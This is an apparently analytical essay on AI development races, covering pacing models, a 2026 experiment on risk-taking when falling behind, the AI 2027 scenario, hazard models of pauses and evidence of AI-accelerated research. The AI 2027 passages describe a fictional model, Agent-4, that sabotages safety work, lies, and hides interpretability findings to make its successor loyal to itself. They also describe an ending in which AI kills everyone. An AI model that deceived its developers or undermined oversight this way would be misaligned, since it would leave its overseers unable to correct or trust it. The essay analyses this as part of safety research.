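The critical delay is about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If one unit of time is five years, a hazard of 0.9 is 18% a year, and work could stay hidden for about three years before pacing failed. At a hazard of 0.6, or 12% a year, the limit would be about five months. Delays like Anthropic's with its Mythos models, from six weeks to more than three months, would hardly matter in the first case but would take up much of the limit in the second. The example's other values are illustrative, so these figures are not estimates for real companies.

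Firms in the middle range can gain from letting others see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the effective delay. This works only if the rival soon learns what the evaluators learn, so a company's right to redact or delay the evaluators' reports would weaken the effect.

This is the opposite of the 2013 finding that knowing one another's capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use the information to detect when a rival breaks an agreement. Information has a similar effect in the 1983 patent models, where a shorter delay in receiving it gives a follower less chance to catch up by surprise, so the follower quits sooner.

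The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is doubtful, because a model that a company uses for its own research could cause a disaster before anyone outside knows about it. A firm racing in secret would then bear that risk before earning anything from the extra capability. This would make secret racing less attractive than it appears in the table, and pacing could still hold with a somewhat longer delay.

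### More firms, slower followers and copying

The model has two firms, but several American and Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to matter. Suppose that two leaders are both at the threshold and willing to pace, but a third firm, 0.3 behind them, will always race. With g at 0.5, the third firm catches up after 0.6 units of time and then moves the frontier past the threshold. The two leaders could still gain by pacing until then, but they could not make the arrangement permanent. Amodei described the same limit for pacing within democracies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, with the countries as the two players.

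The model also gives both firms the same top speed, but a Chinese developer short of chips may be slower than an American leader. If the follower's top speed were no higher than g, it could never catch a leader that paced on the threshold, so the leader could pace forever and keep its lead. The leader might still prefer to race, because the follower would go as fast as it could either way and the leader would get no restraint in return for its own. In the example, pacing would then be worthwhile only with a hazard above 1.0. With a constant hazard of 0.9 the leader would race, and with the rising hazard it would be almost indifferent between racing and pacing. A secure lead gives a company time to be careful, but whether it uses that time depends on how much of the danger it bears itself.

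Copying would probably make pacing easier. In the model, the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's. If the follower could instead copy each advance at once, it would speed up when the leader raced and slow down when the leader did. What the leader gives up by pacing would then fall from (1 − g)α towards (1 − g)(α − β), or from 1.0 towards 0.5 in the example. A lead gained in secret would also disappear soon after release. Measures against distillation make a lead last longer and so raise the reward for racing. They may still be worthwhile, because they may also keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which the model leaves out.

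### Disagreement about the danger

The model assumes that the two firms agree on how dangerous it is to pass the threshold. If they disagree, a single sceptic can stop both from pacing. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is a constant 0.4 and the other believes it is a constant 0.9. The first expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. The second would have paced with a willing partner, but its estimate of 0.9 is below the 1.0 needed to make pacing alone worthwhile, so it races too. In this case, evidence that convinced the sceptic would improve safety more than further warnings to the firm that was already worried.

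In the model, both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers have no agreed measure of how much capability current safety methods can handle, so one company might believe it was pacing while its rival thought it had broken the agreement. If the rival responded to any apparent breach by racing forever, it could start a race by mistake.

In the model, the threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the newest models for their work, a pause would slow them down and make waiting less useful. If a pause freed researchers and chips for safety work, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. The firms in the model cannot shift researchers and chips to safety work, although that is the main thing a real leader could do with its lead.

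The firms in the model count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. In the example, a hazard of 0.4 is too low for two profit-seeking firms to sustain pacing, even though it means a one-in-three chance of disaster within one unit of time.

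## A 2026 experiment on risk-taking by those who fall behind

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower races because it calculates that it will gain by racing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simpler race by paying pairs of volunteers to play rival companies choosing between safe and unsafe development. The results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses (predictions recorded before data collection). The finding in the title comes from later exploratory analyses and holds in only some of the situations the players faced.

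### The game

The players came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to £5.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned more points immediately by choosing Unsafe. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Between rounds, each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

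The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% chance. The loser kept its round payments and faced no risk of a setback.

Both players play the same number of rounds, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins, even if only by one move. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

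| Behaviour | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Getting slightly ahead of a careful rival is therefore very profitable even at the highest risk, but two players who both try to stay ahead can end up much worse off than if both had been careful.

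### The predictions that failed

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected them to play Safe more often at 90%. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how they played, although the researchers had expected a person's general attitude to risk to matter.

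The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing that the first players were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a direct comparison. The difference was not significant in the main regressions, which controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The groups differed in nationality as well as level of risk, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group.

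### The rival's last move and the player's position

The main regressions estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of playing Unsafe, using 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onward. The most consistent predictor was the rival's previous move, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round raised that chance to about 65%.

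Position mattered less, and the evidence for its effect is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. This regression includes each player's first move. Without the first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

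The regression also has an interaction term, which lets the effect of position depend on the player's choice in the previous round. For players who had just played Unsafe, the term adds 0.466 (p = 0.011) to the effect of position, enough to reverse it. Together, the coefficients give four cases.

| Previous round | Coefficient for one step of lead | A 50% chance of playing Unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|
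| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Players chose Unsafe in 58% of rounds, so pairs that had both just played Safe were a minority. In a simpler regression that gives position the same effect in every situation, the coefficient on position is +0.106, just short of significance and in the opposite direction from the paper's title. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" fairly describes players who had played Safe the round before, but not the players as a whole.

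*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also reports that winners played Unsafe more than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. Some difference was inevitable, because under the rules the player with more Unsafe moves wins. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe 80% of the time, another chooses it 40% of the time, and neither considers position. The first will usually be ahead, so the data will show leaders taking more risks than followers. Including the first move and the previous move in the regression removes only part of this distortion. The real tendency to take risks when behind could therefore be stronger than the estimate.

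It could also be weaker. The researchers had preregistered a different regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the one for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), both of borderline significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one move on the next, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

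Pham and colleagues, who include both original researchers, refitted the main regression to the public data and got almost identical coefficients. This checks the calculation but does not replicate the experiment with new players. Pham and colleagues also sorted the players into four rough types. About half started aggressively and tended to copy their rivals, 39% started cautiously, and only 5.6% fitted a pattern of taking risks to catch up.

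Pham and colleagues then had language models play the game and found that the models responded differently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time regardless of position. Some of these choices may reflect confusion more than strategy. A small Qwen model that the researchers examined closely recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

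### A model with four strategies

To explain the players' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which everyone follows one of four strategies. Two of these are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two are to open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Individuals tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

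When individuals in the model respond strongly to earnings, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe does best at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe does best at 90%. Unsafe play then falls from 98% at the middle risk level to 2% at the highest, but real players chose Unsafe equally often at both. The researchers got a better fit by assuming that individuals barely respond to earnings, so that an individual who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62% of the time. They chose this setting to match the data, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

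None of the four strategies depends on whether a player is ahead or behind, so the model cannot test whether falling behind makes people take risks. It does show that being behind can be an advantage in this game. If the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe, a rival that opens with Safe and then copies its opponent finishes half a step behind after nine rounds and keeps 16.6 points. The winner can expect only 11.8 points, because it will probably lose everything to a setback.

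### Earlier experiments with leaders and followers

Economists have run laboratory patent races for more than twenty years, and followers' behavior has varied between experiments. In *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew.

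*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports results closer to the theory. Its players could also learn from a rival's research, provided they were investing themselves. Effort was highest when the two players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. This may be compatible with followers taking more risks to catch up, because the two games reward followers differently. A follower in a patent race saves money by doing less, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's game Unsafe brought more money in every round, so a follower gained nothing immediate by slowing down.

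Tournament experiments come closer to the choice between safety and speed, because they measure risk directly. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put students into groups of three for nine rounds of investment. In each round, a student could stake up to 100 units on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Only the richest student in each group at the end won a prize. When students saw the standings after every round, leaders staked 47 units on average and those behind staked 68. When they saw the standings only every three rounds, the difference appeared only in the last three rounds. A student who would lose anyway gives up nothing by gambling, and this matters more as the end approaches.

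Professional weightlifters, who have much more at stake, also take more risk when they fall behind, unless they are far behind. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so Genakos and Pagliero could measure the risk they chose separately from how well they lifted. A lifter in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same lifter would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place. If companies behave like this, those close enough to catch the leader face the most pressure to cut corners.

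Other work suggests that the pattern depends on the details of the contest. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the contestants' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If the outcomes are linked, a leader can protect its position by making the same bet as its follower. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that were behind going into the final stage. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) found in an experiment that excessive risk-taking increased with the number of contestants.

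### From players to companies

An Unsafe move in the 2026 experiment put only the player's own earnings at risk. A company that rushes a dangerous model may bear only part of the damage, so it has less reason to be careful than the players had. But a company can be hurt by a disaster that a rival causes, which could not happen to a player who lost the race.

The players were also individuals competing for a £2 prize. A company has far more to lose, and its managers, safety staff, lawyers and investors can all influence a decision to release a model. The weightlifters took more risks when behind even though the rewards were large, but they too made personal decisions, with help from a coach. None of these experiments shows how an organisation would behave.

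The experiment also cannot show how much difference a longer lead would make. Everyone started at the same point, and players got ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison group without competition. Kassab and Xie gave some players a head start in their patent races. A similar head start in the safety game, such as two extra steps for one randomly chosen player, would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put people there.

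The players' response to a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to companies than the effect of being ahead or behind. It was the more consistent result in the main regressions, and people in many other repeated games also tend to reciprocate both cooperation and selfishness. But the players saw every Unsafe move as soon as the round ended, whereas a company often has to guess how thoroughly a competitor tested its latest model. If it wrongly concludes that the competitor cut corners, it may cut its own testing.

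## What extra months buy in the AI 2027 scenario and later estimates

Estimates of how much extra months of lead time improve safety rest on forecasters' judgment, because no experiment has compared the safety of systems built by AI companies with longer and shorter leads. Forecasters first presented that judgment as a story, in AI 2027, and later as numerical estimates.

### Two months in a fictional race

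*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese follower DeepCent. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and by August the gap is two months.

Two months is a large lead in the AI 2027 scenario because AI systems do most of the research. OpenBrain's models speed up its algorithm research 25-fold, while DeepCent's models speed up its own tenfold. At OpenBrain's rate, two months of this research equals about four years at the human pace.

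OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to the model, almost as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The team wants to stop using Agent-4. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead. A committee of company and government officials has to decide.

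In the race ending, OpenBrain doesn't use its two-month lead to slow down. It keeps building stronger systems, the government deploys them widely, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

| Date | Safety work at OpenBrain | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Several dozen outside experts join. The team catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read | Two months ahead at the start |
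| December 2027 | Hundreds more researchers test training methods on Safer-1 | Level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2, which has the intended goals, is working on its successor | Level, with far more compute |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 outperforms top human experts at nearly everything | Slightly ahead |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 is far beyond human ability in every field | Ahead, with DeepCent close behind |

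The safety work takes about six months, three times as long as OpenBrain's original lead. OpenBrain gains the extra time because the US government makes five American competitors sell it most of their compute. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Later, American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%.

The original two-month lead also runs out quickly because OpenBrain gives up capability as well as time. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold, so DeepCent can catch up without ever matching Agent-4. A safety margin calculated for a leader that stands still would overestimate the time available to one that has to go back to a weaker model.

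Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a slowdown ending in which people stay in control. The safety work succeeds in the slowdown ending because the premise required it, so the scenario is not evidence that six months would be enough. Even in that ending, some of OpenBrain's safety staff beg for more time in April 2028, and they can't be sure that Safer-4 is aligned. *AI 2027* also warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

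OpenBrain also starts with a larger lead than any real company has now. In July 2027, its American competitors are only approaching the capabilities it had in January. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in late 2026, so neither could have spent two months this way without the other taking the lead.

### Plans for different amounts of time

Greenblatt's 2025 plans range from Plan A (ten years of international cooperation) to Plan D (a small team with little support). Which plan applies depends on willingness as well as time. A company with a nine-month lead has enough time for Plan C, in which it uses its lead for safety work, but it ends up in Plan D if its managers would rather use those months to get further ahead.

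Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses the same letters for slightly different plans. In Plan B, the government builds a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it on safety research done largely by AI. The slowdown ending starts close to Marsh's Plan C, a race between companies in which the leader cares about safety, and moves towards Plan B once the government takes over the competitors' compute. Marsh thinks the existential risk under an international agreement would be about half that under Plan B, and considers Plans C and D worse than Plan B but the most likely. An agreement could also provide far more time than any lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified US–Chinese slowdown that would spread the development of superhuman AI over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

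Marsh is unsure whether a longer American lead would be good overall. It would let the United States spend more on safety without falling behind, and it would give China more reason to want an agreement. But the United States might then see less need for one, and could lose the chance of ten years of cooperation after gaining a year of lead.

### The 2026 worked example

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, gave a numerical example of what extra time might achieve in *How to pace the US frontier*. It considered a "takeoff" that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover.

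The example then adds a regime of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to run. Outside assessors estimate the risk each company is creating, and the government limits it. The group estimates that this could reduce the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

The group offers all of these judgments "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The monthly limit also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A 1% limit fits an 18-month takeoff, but if the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

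The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese developers learn from American models and use American algorithms, so they would slow down too. For a six-month lead to last twelve months, China's pace would have to halve. The lead would last the full year only if every leading American company stopped, because Chinese developers could keep learning from any that continued.

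### What a year of safety research is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, turns the worked example into a mathematical model. Each company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Progress accelerates during the takeoff because total compute doubles every six months and better models make research more productive. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months, and the second half takes three.

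The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. S grows by 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. Since e^(−1.03) is 0.36, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

A month of delay is valuable because knowledge gained early still protects people at the end, when the danger is greatest. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end. A whole month at the final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

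The figure of 0.36 comes from Gan's choice of growth rate for S, not from measurements of safety research. Gan set the rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the worked example. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the takeoff. A year of extra knowledge reduces this to 0.49, and the paused models add 0.02 during the pause, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

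The same formula gives the risk after pauses of other lengths.

| Pause at the start of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 2 months | 69% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% |

OpenBrain's two months would lower the risk by six percentage points, and six months, roughly the latest measured lag of open-weight models, would lower it by 18. These figures are all sensitive to the original judgment about what a year can achieve. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the risk would be 86% at full speed and 60% after a year's pause. If it were a quarter more productive, the figures would be 63% and 25%.

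In the model, a company that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute finishes the takeoff in 22.1 months instead of 18. Progress depends on the square root of research compute, so halving the compute slows research by only 29%. With a fixed stock of chips, the takeoff would then last 25.5 months. But the stock keeps growing, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. To delay the end of the takeoff by a full year, the company has to cut research to 7.7% of its compute.

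### Three racing companies and a common rule

In the main version of Gan's model, three equal companies each choose a fixed research share. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

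Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in total hazard from slowing research enough to delay the finish by one month. This value is high at racing speed and shrinks as research slows, because the longer takeoff has already removed most of the danger. If one rule covers all three companies, delay is worthwhile until another month reduces total hazard by only 0.0025, which equals the 0.25% monthly cost of receiving profits later.

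A racing company stops slowing down much sooner, at 8.3%. Slowing down removes only the third of the hazard that comes from its own research, so the 0.25% loss from waiting becomes 0.75%. The other 7.5% comes from its smaller chance of winning the prize.

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the others | 20 months at the others | 57% |
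| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Restraint by one company alone reduces risk only 27% as much as the common rule does. That company also finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

No current lead is nearly long enough for the rule that stretches the takeoff to 69 months. In the companion paper, Gan sets a 12-month deadline because that is the estimated time a rival would need to catch up. Within that deadline, the best rule for the three companies lowers the risk to 47%. Lowering it to 5.8% takes more than three additional years, which the United States would have only if China also slowed down.

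The 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the number of companies are judgments from the worked example. Gan also assumed how companies divide their compute, how fast it grows and how large the prize is. The race is an input too, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The model's results are the 22.1 months for halved research, the effects of the two common rules, and the effect of one company's restraint. These results show what would follow if companies raced that hard, which the model assumes.

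Greenblatt also put the risk at 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Gan treats this as the top of the range and repeats the calculation with 25%. In that calculation, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the value of a month at racing speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7%.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every company spent 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6% in a race, and to 4.1% if the companies also followed a common rule on research.

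The companies in the model undo part of the benefit by raising the share of their compute used for research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because serving customers earns them nothing during the takeoff. Real companies need that revenue, so the model may overstate how much of the benefit they would undo.

The race also slows to the same pace as under the common rule if every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, because each one's research advances them all. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, copying weakens the reason to race. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and anything they publish would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

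The three companies in the model start level and cannot change speed in response to one another, so there is no leader that could decide to wait. The model estimates what a company would lose by delaying a month, but models like Fudenberg and Koh's are needed to study when a leader would accept that loss.

### Short takeoffs

If takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, Gan cannot fit the model to companies that spend half their compute on research, because no strength of competition in it makes them settle on that share.

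Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In an 18-month takeoff, the benefit is 10.8% a month and the harm is 2.6%. A nine-month takeoff carries the same 75% risk in half the time, so the harm rises to 6.4% a month while the benefit barely changes. The net benefit of a month of delay is then a little over half as large.

Companies still race in a short takeoff. If Gan keeps the strength of competition at its original value, the companies put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and finish a nine-month takeoff in seven months, with a 77% risk. Takeoffs this short are plausible. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from nine to 18 months, and in the race ending of *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months.

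The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Delay is then worth so little that the companies would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize to compete for.

### Early months and late months

One objection to all these estimates is that time alone does not make AI safer. A leader could spend six months on tests that miss the problem, or have too few good researchers to use the time well. Some sceptics expect even a careful, well-meant slowdown to fail because the people running it would not understand the hardest parts of the problem. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not call for a slowdown.

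The AI Futures Project argues that extra months matter more late in the takeoff than early on, because the danger of going too fast is greater by then and smarter AI systems can do much of the safety work. The group therefore criticises fixed limits on research compute, because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak. Under Gan's formulas, too, when companies cut research to 7.7% to gain 12 months, about 11 of those months come before the halfway point in capability.

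But extra months help more early on in these formulas, because Gan assumes safety research is equally productive throughout. A one-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 72%. At the halfway point it lowers the risk only to 74%, because the models in use during the pause are already more dangerous. A month spent with the final model, just before the end, would raise the risk to 86%.

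If better models made safety research twice as productive by the halfway point, a month's pause there would lower the risk to 72%, the same as a month's pause at the start. With any larger improvement, the later pause would lower the risk more. So the disagreement is partly about how much AI speeds up safety research, which researchers could try to measure. The timing of the pause also affects the 0.36 figure, because the AI Futures Project's 40% was for a regime meant to gain time late in the takeoff, while Gan treated it as the result of a pause at the beginning.

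A company can also make late months less dangerous by switching off its newest model and working with an older one. Gan's model does not allow this, because capability in it never falls. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to do this because its strongest model, Agent-4, cannot be trusted with the research. Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret what goes on inside AI systems, but it hid the results so it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety research starts to succeed only after the company replaces Agent-4 with a model that is less than a third as fast at research but whose reasoning the staff can read.

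## Faster AI research in 2026 and whether a short lead grows

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models make its algorithm research 25 times faster. The best measurement of a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment was based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. A company that speeds up first may pull away from its rivals, depending on how soon they speed up too.

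### Anthropic's pace

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models it has not released. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR allows for more uncertainty than that interval covers and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's is higher because it adds newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

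The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

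METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, in which case Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they are compatible with a doubling of the overall pace. If 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, went no faster, the work as a whole would take about half as long.

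Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. He also called the details commercially sensitive. If McCandlish is right about the roadmap, rivals could copy at least part of Anthropic's advantage.

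A rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it began to benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, rather than because AI was assisting its research. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments running since that year, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the whole frontier to April 2024, but Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026, for which the public data are thinnest.

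OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records show that AI is doing more of their research work, but not yet all of it alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

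### A threshold and new forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic first said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current models.

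In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

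In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

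Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts of this kind rely too heavily on benchmarks. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. This is a fair objection to the forecast dates, but it has less force against METR's factor of two, which measures how fast the models are improving and not how much of the research they can do unaided.

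### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's acceleration shows up in a different measure, the loss of its base models on text from the company's own code that they had not seen in training. OpenAI charts this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

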